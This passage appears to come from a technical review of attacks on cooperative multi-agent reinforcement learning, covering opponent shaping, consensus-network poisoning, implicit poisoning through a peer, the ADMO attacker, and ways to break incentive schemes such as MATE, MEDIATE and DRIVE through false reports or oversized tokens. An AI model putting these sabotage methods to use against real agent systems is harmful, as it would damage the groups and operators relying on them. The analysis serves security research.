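Two extortioners don't necessarily harm each other. When Weis and colleagues trained two of them together, each pushed the other towards cooperation. Two M-FOS agents also ended up cooperating, at −1.01 each, after a training schedule that started them against ordinary learners and gradually switched them to playing each other. The LOLA crashes in Chicken show that such cooperation can't be relied on in every game.

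High scores don't always come from shaping. In the Coin Game, two players collect coins of two colours. A player earns 1 for any coin, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. In Lu and colleagues' results, M-FOS scored 44.26 and an ordinary learner −24.62, a total of less than 20, whereas two M-FOS agents together scored about 41. These scores don't support the description in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), which uses M-FOS as a case study and says it guides an ordinary learner towards socially optimal cooperation in this game. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) found that knowing how to move around and collect coins is enough to stop a beginner from learning. It recommends testing against partners that have already learned the game.

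M-FOS also needs many practice runs against partners that start afresh each time, whereas an attacker in a live LIO group gets only one. But LIO's algorithm is public, so the attacker could practise on simulated copies first.

### Reciprocators retaliate through their actions

Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, designed agents called Reciprocators that return both favours and harm. A Reciprocator estimates how much each of its partner's actions raised or lowered its own expected return, compared with what the partner usually does. It adds these effects to a running balance and subtracts its own effects on the partner. At each step, it receives an extra reward:

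extra reward = current balance × effect of its own action on the partner

Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma have been cooperating half the time. In immediate payoffs, one cooperation is then worth 1 more than usual to the other player, and one defection is worth 1 less. If the partner cooperates, the balance becomes +1, and the Reciprocator gets an extra 1 for cooperating and −1 for defecting. This difference of 2 outweighs the 1 it would otherwise gain by defecting. If the partner defects, the balance becomes −1 and the signs reverse, so the Reciprocator has an added reason to defect.

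Partial communication has no direct equivalent here, because a Reciprocator sends no payments that a partner could ignore. Its retaliation lowers the partner's extrinsic reward, which a selfish agent tries to maximise.

In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, an ordinary learner paired with a Reciprocator scored −1.06, close to full cooperation, and the Reciprocator scored −1.03. LOLA scored −1.08 against the Reciprocator's −1.05. M-FOS beat the Reciprocator, but by only 0.08 (−0.98 to −1.06). In Zhou and colleagues' own test of M-FOS against an ordinary learner, M-FOS won by 1.23 (−0.65 to −1.88).

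Part of this resistance comes from updating slowly, because a Reciprocator learns its partner's usual behaviour from many past episodes. If it used only the latest one, a partner could defect for a while to lower the Reciprocator's expectations, and the partner's normal behaviour would then count as a favour.

The same comparison with usual behaviour has a drawback, because cooperation adds nothing to the balance once a partner cooperates every time. In one set of experiments, the Reciprocator then began to exploit the ordinary learner it had taught to cooperate. The learner defected more, the balance started to matter again, and the cycle repeated. Zhou and colleagues also chose the weight of the extra reward by hand, and they didn't test M-FOS against Reciprocators outside the simplest form of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents that resist exploitation can still be vulnerable to sabotage, and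 the 2026 PIMbot paper reports an attack that broke up cooperation among Reciprocators.

### One agent can redirect a network that averages

Ignoring others can do much more damage when agents share estimates instead of payments. In consensus-based learning, each agent sees only its own reward but tries to maximise the team's average. Each agent estimates the team's average reward, now and in the future, sends its estimates to its neighbours, and then replaces them with a weighted average of its own and theirs. *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta, 2021) studies what happens if one agent keeps sending its estimates but skips the averaging.

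Suppose there are five agents, and each honest agent gives equal weight to all five estimates. The attacker keeps its estimate at 10, and the other four start at 0. The honest agents' estimates rise to 2 after one round of averaging, 3.6 after two, about 8.9 after ten, and about 9.9 after twenty. In the real algorithm, the honest agents' rewards also affect their estimates, but the learning steps shrink over time while the averaging continues at full strength.

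Figura and colleagues prove that every agent's estimates converge to values that fit only the attacker's rewards. The agents' policies then settle at a local maximum of the attacker's objective, or close to it if the estimates are imprecise. The attacker can make up the rewards it learns from, and so choose the objective that the whole network optimizes. The proof assumes a single attacker and estimates that are linear in their parameters.

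The attack was also tested with neural networks, which the proof doesn't cover. Five agents on a 6×6 grid each had a target square and lost reward for being far from it or for colliding. After 200 episodes of training, all the agents in an honest group reached their targets in the simulation shown. When one agent was an attacker, only that agent reached its target.

LIO recipients are better protected in one respect, because they keep learning from their own extrinsic reward and an attacker has to outweigh it with the rewards it gives them. In the averaging scheme, an honest agent's own reward eventually has no influence on its estimates. The attack also made the agents' reward estimates converge more slowly than in the honest group. An agent that doesn't adapt therefore doesn't always make learning easier for the rest, which is another reason to doubt the 2026 paper's explanation of the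 faster escapes.

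## What can an attacker do with its own actions, alone or combined with incentives?

An attacker can also harm its group by acting badly in the environment, without changing the payments. Nikkhoo and colleagues tried two such attacks on LIO agents in Escape Room. In the bypass policy, the attacker overrides whatever it has learned and never leaves the start. In the reverse policy, it keeps learning but tries to earn as little reward as possible.

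### Idling blocks only groups with no spare agent

An escape takes M + 1 agents, so whether the group survives an attacker depends on how many honest agents remain.

| Game | Agents an escape requires | Honest agents | Result with one attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ER(2,1)** | 2 | 1 | The group fails |
| **ER(4,3)** | 4 | 3 | The group fails |
| **ER(4,2)** | 3 | 3 | The group escapes |

Both attacks followed this pattern. ER(N, M) is therefore redundant only if N is at least M + 2.

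In ER(2,1) and ER(4,3), the honest agents eventually gave up because each does best by staying put when no one can escape and every move carries a penalty of 1. Incentives can't get an idler to move, because it doesn't act on anything it learns.

In ER(4,2), the group's success rate doesn't reflect the reward lost when one agent idles. The maximum total falls to 10 − 2 = 8, compared with 18 for four honest agents, although Nikkhoo and colleagues say that the agents still reach the best total reward. A free-rider at the door would also leave the other three with 8 to share, so idling reduces their reward just as much, but the attacker gives up the 10 it would get by free-riding.

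### An agent that tries to lose

The reverse policy changes one sign in the policy-gradient update, so that a higher return makes an action less likely:

θ′ = θ − β · Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | oₜ) · Gₜ

The return Gₜ includes payments, so the attacker also learns to avoid whatever the others pay it to do. If a partner in ER(2,1) offers 2 for pulling the lever, the lever becomes worth 1 instead of −1, which gives an agent that minimizes its return a new reason to avoid it. Without payments, the attacker's lowest possible return is about −4.9, which it gets by moving at all five steps. An escape would end the episode and stop those losses, so the attacker also has a reason to keep the group inside.

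A partner that understood this could exploit it. Suppose the partner waits at the door and gives the attacker a reward of 2 for every step it spends anywhere except the lever. Moving between the start and the door then earns the attacker a net reward of 1 per step, while pulling the lever earns −1. The attacker would pull the lever, and the partner would escape. This follows from the rules of the game, but Nikkhoo and colleagues didn't test it. A giver in the decentralised version of LIO is unlikely to find this strategy, because it assumes that recipients want more reward.

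### Steering a learner through a peer's behaviour

An idler that makes its partners give up has changed what they learn, even though it never touched their rewards. Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study the general form of this attack. A victim learns alongside one other agent, its peer, which normally follows a fixed default policy. The attacker takes control of the peer during training and changes its behaviour so that the victim's best response becomes a target policy of the attacker's choosing. To avoid attention, it changes the peer as little as possible:

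minimise Cost(π₁, π₁⁰), subject to: victim's return from the target ≥ its return from any alternative + ε

Here π₁⁰ is the peer's default policy and π₁ is the altered one. The cost measures how far the peer's action probabilities move in each state. The margin ε allows for a victim that adopts a policy slightly worse than the best. Alternative policies count only if they differ from the target policy in states that the target policy reaches.

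In ER(2,1), idling meets this condition when the attacker wants the victim to stay at the start, because with an idle peer, staying earns 0 and moving can only lose reward. Actions alone cannot achieve some other targets. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, no behaviour by the peer can make cooperation the best response, though a peer that copies the victim's last move can do so in the repeated game. An incentive channel would let the attacker make cooperation the best response in either version, by giving the victim a reward above 1 for cooperating.

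Mohammadi and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any behaviour by the peer can force a given target. No efficient method can decide every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. An attacker that can set rewards to any value doesn't face this problem, because it can always make the target the best policy.

The problem is hard because the peer's policy changes both the reward in each state and how often the victim reaches that state, and these two effects multiply in the victim's return. The problem becomes easy to solve if the peer's actions don't influence which state comes next and the target policy keeps visiting every state.

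NP-hardness describes the worst case, so an attacker may still find a good attack in an ordinary one. Mohammadi and colleagues' search method holds fixed how often each state is visited, solves the resulting easier problem, changes the peer's policy slightly, and then recalculates the frequencies. They tested it on a nine-state navigation task, where the peer normally moved left and the attacker wanted the victim always to move right, and on an inventory task, where the victim ordered stock for a warehouse and the attacker controlled demand. The method found attacks that changed the peer's normal policy less than simple hand-written attacks did. Forcing the target policy became harder when the victim tolerated worse policies or when the attacker controlled the peer only part of the time.

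All of these experiments had two agents. Mohammadi and colleagues expect the calculation to become harder with more agents, but suggest that an attacker could exploit conflicts among its victims to lower its costs.

An outsider that can override other agents' actions has much more control. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* describes an attack for games in which, at every state, some combination of actions is worse for every agent than the target actions, which the attacker wants the agents to learn. If any agent deviates from its target action, the attacker sends the environment either the target actions or the harmful ones, chosen at random. With two agents, the chance that the target actions are sent is 75% if one agent complied and 50% if neither did. Each agent therefore does better by complying, whatever the other does.

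### Misleading teammates that have stopped learning

An attacker's behaviour can also mislead agents whose policies are already fixed. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) puts one attacker into a trained team. The attacker takes only ordinary actions, but these change what its teammates observe and therefore what they do. The attacker doesn't know its teammates' parameters, although it trains in a simulator where it can see the full state of the game.

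To train such an attacker, the researchers needed a measure of its influence. A common choice is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the attacker's action reduces uncertainty about a teammate's next action:

I = H(teammate's action) − H(teammate's action | attacker's action)

H stands for uncertainty, and both terms are conditioned on the state of the game and the teammates' current actions. When the teammates are fixed, the attacker can raise this measure by adapting its moves to theirs, which makes each side's actions easy to predict from the other's but does no damage. Li and colleagues therefore drop the second term. They also replace the general aim of making teammates unpredictable with a specific target action for each one. A second agent learns by trial and error to pick combinations of targets that harm the whole team. The attacker's reward is the harm to the team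 plus a weight λ times its success in pushing teammates towards their targets.

Li and colleagues tested the attack on ten small wheeled robots that had learned to gather in one place. Under older attacks, the attacker drove away and the other nine gathered as usual. Under the new attack, the attacker lured one of the nine away with it. In simulations, the method beat rival attacks in 10 of 12 tasks. In a StarCraft battle of ten units against eleven, the attacker's teammates split into two groups that reached the enemy at different times, and they spread their fire over many targets instead of destroying the enemies one by one.

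Li and colleagues then removed each of the method's two parts in turn on two of the tasks, and each removal weakened the attack. On one task, restoring the uncertainty term that the method drops made the attack weaker than an older one that had neither part.

The attacker can be a bystander rather than a member of the team. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* trained bystanders to interfere with already trained agents in StarCraft and in a driving simulator. The bystanders earned reward for damage to the victims and delays to their task. Because the bystanders saw only part of the game, a network estimated their reward at each step. It was trained so that its estimates for an episode added up to the final result.

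| Task | Victims' success rate without attack | With neutral attackers |
|---|---|---|
| One marine against one | 100% | 4% |
| One colossus against 30 zerglings | 100% | 10% |
| Eight marines against eight | 95% | 8% |
| Ten mixed units against ten | 96% | 0% |
| Motorway driving | 100% | 12% |
| Driving through an intersection | 72% | 28% |

The paper's summary that success fell to 10% or less everywhere is wrong for the two driving tasks. Those tasks also had many attackers, three against three victims on the motorway and three against one at the intersection. Even so, the StarCraft results are striking given that the attackers take no part in the fight.

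A spare agent protects a team against a member that does nothing, but much less against one that misdirects the others. For example, a team of ten fighters can do without one of them more easily than it can recover when one member misdirects the others and the team arrives in two halves.

### How ADMO combines payments and actions

The 2026 PIMbot paper introduces an attacker that learns both what to pay and how to act. The method, called adaptive multi-objective optimisation (ADMO), trains the attacker's policy parameters θ and incentive parameters η together. It tries to minimise two losses:

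L_inc = −(attacker's return − average return of the others) + β_b · cost of payments

L_pol = −s · W + λ_d · ½ · Σᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ_ref)²

Minimising L_inc widens the attacker's lead over the other agents while limiting the incentives it gives them. In L_pol, W is the group's total return and the switch s is either +1 or −1. The last term keeps the policy close to a recent copy, θ_ref, so that it doesn't change too abruptly.

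Both returns depend on the attacker's payments and actions, so L_inc and L_pol each train both θ and η, even though their names suggest that L_inc trains only the payments and L_pol only the actions.

### The switch between helping and sabotage

Minimising −s·W raises the group's total return when s is +1 and lowers it when s is −1. So +1 should produce an attacker that takes a larger share while the group does well, and −1 should produce a saboteur. The paper's commentary reverses this, associating s = +1 with "adversarial pressure" and s = −1 with shaping the others through the attacker's policy. Anyone who followed it and chose +1 for sabotage would train an attacker to help the group. The paper doesn't report which value each experiment used.

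Even s = −1 doesn't guarantee sabotage, because L_inc still rewards the attacker for getting ahead. The table shows this for ER(2,1) with both losses weighted ½, excluding payments and the penalty for policy changes. Higher values are better for the attacker.

| Outcome | Attacker's lead | Group total | Value if s = +1 | Value if s = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker leaves by the door, partner pulls the lever | 11 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
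| Both stay at the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacker pulls the lever, partner leaves by the door | −11 | 9 | −1 | −10 |

With equal weights, even the supposed saboteur prefers escaping to keeping both agents inside. It prefers to block the escape only if the weight on L_pol is above 0.55.

The switch has another weakness in LIO, where W includes incentives that are not deducted from the giver's reward. An attacker with s = +1 can raise W just by giving larger incentives, even if the group doesn't perform any better.

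### Finding a direction that lowers both losses

ADMO chooses the weights afresh at each update. Let g_inc and g_pol be the gradients of the two losses. ADMO looks for weights α₁ and α₂ that add up to 1 and make the combined gradient

g* = α₁·g_inc + α₂·g_pol

as short as possible. If the shortest combination isn't zero, a small step against it lowers both losses. If it is zero, no small step can improve one loss without making the other worse or leaving it unchanged, and the attacker has reached what the paper calls a Pareto-stationary point.

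Suppose the attacker had only two parameters, with g_inc = (2, 0) and g_pol = (−1, 1). The gradients have opposite signs in the first parameter. Equal weights give (0.5, 0.5), and a small step against that vector lowers L_inc but leaves L_pol unchanged. The shortest weighted average is (0.2, 0.6), with weights of 0.4 on g_inc and 0.6 on g_pol. A small step against it lowers both losses at the same rate.

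ADMO also sets a minimum for each weight, starting at 0.1, and adjusts it during training using running averages of the group's success and the variability of payments. The paper gives no formula for this adjustment. A high minimum can undo the method's benefit. If α₁ had to be at least 0.7 in this example, the combined gradient would be (1.1, 0.3), and a step against it would make L_pol worse.

The published equations also contain what looks like a mistake. The formula for the weights gives only the amount by which each one exceeds its minimum, here 0.3 and 0.5, and the update rule uses these numbers without adding the minimums back. The difference is small while the minimums are 0.1, but it grows if they rise. (The released code may handle this correctly.)

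The attacker then passes g* to AdamW, a standard optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter separately. On the first update in the example, AdamW would move both parameters by about the same amount, and L_pol would again not change. The method is therefore a sensible way to balance the two aims, but it doesn't guarantee that each actual update serves both. The paper leaves a convergence analysis to future work.

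ADMO limits payments through the β_b term and the attacker's budget for each episode. Because the budget resets each episode, it doesn't limit total payments over thousands of episodes. The paper doesn't give the budget's size, so readers can't tell whether it ever restricted payments.

### ADMO's results against LIO

In Escape Room, the ADMO attacker earned noticeably more than the LIO agents around it, whose rewards fell or became more variable. Episodes grew slightly longer in some versions of the game. This looks more like private gain than sabotage. Partial communication had already produced a similar advantage in ER(2,1) and ER(4,2).

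ADMO had little effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the 2026 PIMbot paper reports that success rates stayed flat and both agents' rewards were close to zero. But every outcome in this game gives the pair a total between −4 and −2, so both rewards can't be near zero unless the curves include payments or use a different scale. An attacker that merely ignored payments earned more than its partner in the same game, so ADMO seems to have achieved less than one of the simple attacks it was meant to improve on.

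The paper also tested LIO in Stag Hunt, where each agent hunts either a stag or a hare. A stag is worth 5 but requires all agents, while a hare is worth 1 whatever the others do. Averaged across ten runs, honest groups of two, three or four agents gradually got better at catching the stag over 5,000 episodes. With an ADMO attacker in the group, average success fell towards zero.

### ADMO's results against Reciprocators

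The largest effects came against Reciprocators, the agents that return favours and harm through their ordinary actions.

| Game | Success, all honest | Success with an ADMO attacker | Can the others succeed without the attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ER(4,3)** | 80–90% | Near zero | No |
| **ER(4,2)** | 80–90% | Below 30% | Yes |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma, 2 to 4 players** | About 90% | Below 10% | No, if success means that all cooperate |
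| **Stag Hunt, 2 to 4 players** | 80–90% | Near zero | No |

Most of these results don't support the paper's conclusion that ADMO is a powerful threat to advanced learning methods. In ER(4,3) and Stag Hunt, one agent that refuses to cooperate is enough to make the group fail, so an attacker that always stayed at the start or always hunted hares would have the same effect without learning, payments or adaptive weights.

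The Stag Hunt figures also make it unclear how the paper measures success. The paper divides the environment reward by 5, so a group that gave up on the stag and caught only hares should score 20%, not zero. Either the measure leaves out hares, or the honest agents kept hunting a stag they could no longer catch. In the second case, the attack also stopped them from learning to hunt hares, the obvious safe alternative, which would be a more interesting result than the loss of the stag.

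In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one defector is again enough to prevent full cooperation. The paper doesn't define success for this game, so a rate below 10% could mean that the Reciprocators were exploited while they cooperated or that they defected in return. The paper describes the outcome as a shift to widespread defection, which would make sense for a saboteur. With s = −1 and equal weights, mutual cooperation is worth 1 per round to the attacker and mutual defection is worth 2, so retaliation serves the attacker's objective. A Reciprocator's threat to defect can deter only an agent that seeks its own reward. Zhou and colleagues tested Reciprocators only against such agents, never against one that tries to lower everyone's reward.

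None of these experiments clearly shows what an attacker gains by combining payments with actions. Reciprocators have no channel for paying each other, and the 2026 paper doesn't describe adding one. Without one, ADMO could influence them only through its actions in the game.

### ER(4,2) is the informative case

Three honest agents can still escape in ER(4,2), so a success rate below 30% needs more explanation than a missing helper. It is even lower than chance would suggest. If the attacker idles and each of the other three picks one of the three places at random, two of them land on the lever and one on the door with probability 1/9 at each step. Over a five-step episode, the chance of at least one escape is

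1 − (8/9)⁵ ≈ 45%

If the Reciprocator experiments kept the five-step limit, the honest agents did worse than they would have by moving at random. They had probably learned to avoid the moves that lead to an escape.

Retaliation could be the reason. Suppose the attacker has harmed the others and then waits at the door. Any two agents that pull the lever give it a reward of 10, and a Reciprocator that holds a negative balance against it is penalized for doing so. If the penalty is large enough, the Reciprocators stop pulling the lever, which also traps the honest agent that wanted to leave. Retaliation in a two-player game hurts only the agent that deserves it and the one that retaliates, but here it would hurt everyone. Zhou and colleagues tested only pairs of agents.

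A simpler explanation for the low success rate is that Reciprocators may be bad at reorganising when one of four agents drops out. LIO groups did reorganise when their attacker idled, but the 2026 paper doesn't report the same test with Reciprocators, so the fall from 80–90% to below 30% has no proper baseline.

The paper contains no ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see what it contributes. It reports no runs with either loss switched off or the weights fixed, and it doesn't compare ADMO with the simpler attacks in the same setting. Li and colleagues did run ablations on their attack, and the results show which parts mattered. For ADMO, removing a loss wouldn't be enough to separate the effect of payments from that of actions, because each loss trains both. A better test would use LIO agents in ER(4,2) and compare three attackers: one that idles, one that learns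 how to act but always pays zero, and the full ADMO attacker. If the full attacker did clearly more damage than the one that couldn't pay, that would show that payments matter.

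## Do other ways of exchanging incentives share the weakness?

In LIO, only the sending agent's own program limits the incentives it sends, so a dishonest agent can send anything. Other schemes set limits through the environment, a token of fixed value, a number the group agrees on, neighbours' reports of their rewards, or a contract. Each blocks some of the attacks that work on LIO, but all still depend on someone's honesty. This section compares them by which agents must send, answer and report as the scheme prescribes (protocol compliance), and what happens if one doesn't. Experiments on this are rare outside the papers on fixed tokens, so most of the attacks in this comparison are calculated from the published rules.

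### Gifting, with and without a budget

*Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) made sending a reward an ordinary action and tested it in Harvest, a game in which ten agents pick apples. Apples grow back more slowly when fewer remain nearby. If the agents pick every apple in a patch, none grow back there during that episode. An agent can use a step to fire a "gifting beam", which splits a reward of 1 equally among the agents it reaches.

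The experiment compared three gifting rules. Under zero-sum gifting, the giver loses what it gives. With a fixed budget, the giver can give away up to 40 per episode without losing any reward itself. A replenishable budget starts at zero and grows by 1 for every two apples the agent picks. Only the zero-sum group avoided a long period of overharvesting. The other groups, including one without gifts, had low returns for about 2,000 episodes before they recovered.

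The environment carries out each gift, so a giver can't rewrite the limit as it can in LIO, and no agent can send 50 at once. Zero-sum gifting subtracts each gift from the giver's reward, which deters only an agent that wants reward. A saboteur could fire the beam at all 1,000 steps of an episode and give away 1,000. Its total reward can fall below zero, since Lupu and Precup's agents gave away more than they had collected early in training. A fixed budget would limit the saboteur to 40, but it would also let a selfish attacker give away that 40 without losing any reward. A designer worried about both attackers would have to combine the rules.

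A replenishable budget gives the most influence to whoever picks the most apples. In Harvest, that may well be the agent doing the damage.

Gifts also have limited benefits for honest agents. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell point out in *Get It in Writing* (2022) that gifting can't change a game's Nash equilibria. In a single game, an agent does better by keeping its reward than by giving it away, whatever the others do. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) studies zero-sum gifts in games with several equilibria, where gifts might make agents more likely to reach the best one.

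### Fixed tokens limit the size of a payment, on paper

Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Cooperation from Mutual Acknowledgment Exchange*, replaced variable payments with tokens of a fixed value x, normally 1. Their method, Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange (MATE), adds two rounds of messages after every step:

1. An agent that is doing at least as well as it expected, counting both its reward and its estimate of future reward, sends a token worth x to each neighbour.
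2. Each neighbour checks whether its own reward plus x would leave it doing at least as well as it expected. If so, it answers +x. Otherwise it answers −x.

An agent then learns from the sum of its own reward, the largest token it received and the lowest answer it received. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with x = 1, two cooperators each get −1 + 1 + 1 = 1. If only one agent cooperates, the defector gets 0 − 1 = −1 because the cooperator rejects its token, and the cooperator gets −3 + 1 = −2. Cooperating is therefore better than defecting by 2 against a cooperator, and the two choices are equally good against a defector.

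Phan and colleagues take the lowest answer because, in a sum, several satisfied neighbours could outweigh one that was being exploited. If every token is worth x, taking the largest token and the lowest answer also keeps an agent's total between r − x and r + 2x, where r is its own reward. LIO's recipients have no such limit. But MATE's published algorithm never compares a token's value with x, so a token of 50 would become the largest and be added in full to the recipient's reward. This check would be easy to add to MATE, since every honest token has the same value.

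An attacker can do harm without exceeding the limit on message size. Suppose a partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma always cooperates, never sends a token and rejects every token it receives. Cooperating with it yields −1 − 1 = −2 and defecting yields 0 − 1 = −1, so the learner does better by defecting, even though no message is larger than 1.

### What happened when one MATE agent broke the protocol

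Phan and colleagues tested three kinds of protocol breach in a four-player version of the Coin Game and a 12-agent version of Harvest. Each group had one deviating agent, and they ran each condition 20 times.

| What the deviating agent does | Result in the four-player Coin Game | Result in Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Takes no part in the exchange and learns only from extrinsic reward | The least cooperation of the three | No loss |
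| Sends no tokens, but accepts and answers those it gets | Group reward below that of LIO agents | No loss |
| Sends tokens but ignores the answers, so no rejection can lower its reward | Group reward slightly above that of LIO agents | No loss |

All three groups in the Coin Game did worse than a fully compliant MATE group but better than ordinary learners.

*Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Phan, Sommer and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the same work, attributes the difference between the games to which agents exchange tokens with each other. All agents in the Coin Game are neighbours, so one deviation can affect everyone, whereas agents in Harvest exchange tokens only with those they can see. This is plausible, but the deviating agent also made up a quarter of the group in the Coin Game and only a twelfth in Harvest,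 and the experiments don't separate the two explanations.

These are tests of free-riding, because each breach lets the agent avoid penalties. The agent that ignores answers behaves much like an attacker using partial communication. None of the deviating agents sent false rejections or oversized tokens. The results cover the group's reward and cooperation, but not the deviating agent's own reward.

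Results in the 2024 paper hint at what oversized tokens could do. When every agent in the four-player Coin Game used tokens worth more than 1, a single agent often managed to "bribe" the others to move elsewhere and collected the coins alone, even though all of them were following the protocol. In Harvest, when tokens were worth more than 2, neighbours gained more reward by doing nothing and thanking each other than by picking apples.

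Phan and colleagues also made messages fail at random, which resembles an agent that sometimes stays silent. Cooperation in the Coin Game was already falling when 10% of messages failed, but groups in Harvest still performed well at 40%.

### Agreeing on a token's value

A fixed token works only if it suits the game's rewards. *MEDIATE* (Altmann, Winter and colleagues, 2024) lets the agents work out the token's value. Each agent starts with a token of 0.1 and adjusts it every ten episodes, in proportion to the relative change in its estimate of future reward. The agents then average their tokens.

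Experiments in the two-player Coin Game show why the agents need to agree on a token value. Cooperation was highest when both tokens were worth 1 or both were worth 2. It was lower when one agent used 1 and the other used 2, and it kept falling as the gap widened. An agent with a much larger token could strongly influence its partner but was little influenced in return. The paper calls this a "manipulative form of cooperation".

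MEDIATE uses additive secret sharing to keep individual tokens private. An agent with a token of 1 might split it into shares of 5, −7 and 3, keep one share and send the others to different neighbours. Each agent adds up the shares it holds and announces the sum. These sums add up to the total of all tokens, so everyone can compute the average without learning anyone else's token.

A single dishonest agent can set that average to any value. If three honest agents enter 1 and the attacker enters 13, the average is 4. In the MATE experiments, a token of 4 left the four-player Coin Game group with less reward than agents moving at random. If the attacker enters −3, the average is 0 and the incentives disappear. The secret sharing also hides which agent lied. In one version of MEDIATE, each agent starts its next adjustment from the agreed value, so a single lie would carry over into later rounds.

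The method works well with honest agents. In a six-player Coin Game, agents using this version collected their own colour 50% of the time, compared with 39% for MATE and 17% for LIO. Altmann and colleagues describe the design as robust to defectors in theory but say it still needs testing with adversaries. Its use of an ordinary average gives little reason to expect that robustness.

Mizuno, Namikoshi and Sakurai (2026), in *Social Influence-Based Mutual Acknowledgement Token Exchange (Student Abstract)*, adapt MATE's token by having agents share how much their situations have improved and punish themselves when rewards are unequal. This newer variant learned faster than MATE in a four-agent game, but it raises the same concern because an attacker could misreport its improvement and skip the self-punishment.

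### How DRIVE swaps the payoffs of defector and victim

In DRIVE, which exchanges reward differences instead of tokens, an agent that is doing at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours as a request. Each neighbour answers with

answer = neighbour's average reward − requester's latest reward

where the average covers the current batch of training. A negative answer means that the requester is doing better than the neighbour usually does. Every agent then learns from

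total = own reward + lowest answer it received − lowest answer it sent

with either term set to zero if there were no such answers. The subtraction means that an agent with a complaint receives compensation for it.

Suppose agent 1 keeps defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma while agent 2 cooperates. Agent 1 gets 0 and sends that figure as a request. Agent 2 has been averaging −3, so it answers −3 − 0 = −3. It sends no request of its own because it is doing worse than it expected. Agent 1's total is 0 + (−3) = −3, and agent 2's is −3 − (−3) = 0. The two have swapped payoffs:

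| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | 0, −3 |
| **Defect** | −3, 0 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating is now better by 2 whatever the other player does. Altmann and colleagues prove that the same swap makes cooperation the best choice in any two-player Prisoner's Dilemma. The proof is about incentives and doesn't guarantee that agents will learn to cooperate.

The full swap requires sustained exploitation. If agent 2 had been averaging −1 before a first, isolated defection, it would answer with about −1, and the defector would end up with about −1, the same as if it had cooperated.

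When an agent with one neighbour sends a request in DRIVE, its own reward cancels out (r + average − r), leaving only the neighbour's average. The agent then has no reason to profit at the neighbour's expense, but it knows that average only from the neighbour's report.

### What happens when an agent doesn't comply with DRIVE

Altmann and colleagues go through the possible breaches in an appendix. With the payoffs used here, their cases for one defector and one cooperator give the following results.

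| Behaviour | Defector's total | Cooperator's total |
|---|---|---|
| Both comply | −3 | 0 |
| The defector sends no request | 0 | −3 |
| The cooperator doesn't answer | 0 | −3 |
| One of them sends false figures | Depends on the lie | Depends on the lie |
| Neither complies | 0 | −3 |

A defector that sends no request receives no answer, so it keeps its whole gain. A successful defector loses nothing by giving up reciprocal exchange, because its neighbours are doing worse than it is and an honest answer from any of them would lower its total. The appendix is therefore more convincing on this point than the paper's main text, which says that such an agent "does not gain a stable advantage" because it gives up the benefits of exchange.

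The gain might still be temporary. The victim could learn to defect, which would leave both players with −2, but by then cooperation would have collapsed. Or the victim could send a request. Once it expects −3, another −3 is no worse than expected, so the protocol has it send one. The defector would then have to answer with 0 − (−3) = 3 and subtract 3 from its own total. But an agent that already skips its requests can easily skip this step too.

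Silence from the other side is just as effective. A victim has no motive to withhold its answer, but an attacker does. If it cooperates and never answers, its partner faces the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma again and learns to defect. In a larger group, another neighbour's honest answer can still penalise a defector that sends requests. (The published pseudocode sets the lowest answer to infinity before any answers arrive and doesn't reset it, so a literal implementation would give an infinite reward to a requester that nobody answered.)

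### One false answer outweighs any number of honest ones

Suppose a cooperator and all its neighbours have been getting 3 per step. Each honest answer to the cooperator's request is 3 − 3 = 0. If one neighbour answers −100 instead, the lowest answer is −100, and the cooperator's total is

3 + (−100) = −97

It has done nothing wrong. Under the same formula, the liar subtracts −100 from its own total and ends up with 103, so DRIVE gives even a selfish agent a reason to exaggerate its complaints.

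Altmann and colleagues had good reason to use the minimum, because it counts the most exploited agent's complaint in full however large the group is. If a defector in a group of 12 exploits one neighbour, which answers −3, and the other ten agents answer 0, the average answer is about −0.27. That wouldn't outweigh a gain of 1 from defecting, but the minimum, −3, would. However, the minimum also counts a false complaint in full, and a larger group is more likely to contain an agent that lies.

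Switching to an average would reduce the effect of −100 to about −9, but the liar could restore the full effect by reporting −1,100. Robust averaging, which limits the influence of extreme reports, would be harder to manipulate.

The main text of the paper acknowledges that false answers could lead to unjustified penalties, but its appendix says that misreporting doesn't fundamentally break the mechanism as long as most answers are truthful. That is wrong when the mechanism takes the minimum answer, since ten honest answers of 0 do nothing to offset one of −100. Taking the minimum does protect against lies in the opposite direction, because an accomplice that answers +100 to shield a defector achieves nothing if the victim answers honestly.

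A neighbour that always answered −100 might do little lasting harm, because the DRIVE experiments normalised returns, which removes a penalty that is the same at every step. If it sent false answers only after the victim cooperated, much smaller lies would teach the victim to stop cooperating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating is better than defecting by 2 under DRIVE, so an answer just below −2 is enough to make the victim prefer defecting.

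An attacker can also lie in its requests. Altmann and colleagues discuss requests sent at the wrong time, which they consider mostly harmless, but not requests that state a false reward. Suppose a neighbour's reward and average are both 3, and the attacker claims to have just earned 103. The neighbour calculates 3 − 103 = −100 and subtracts that from its own reward, which raises it to 103. The neighbour also sends −100 back, but the attacker can ignore it.

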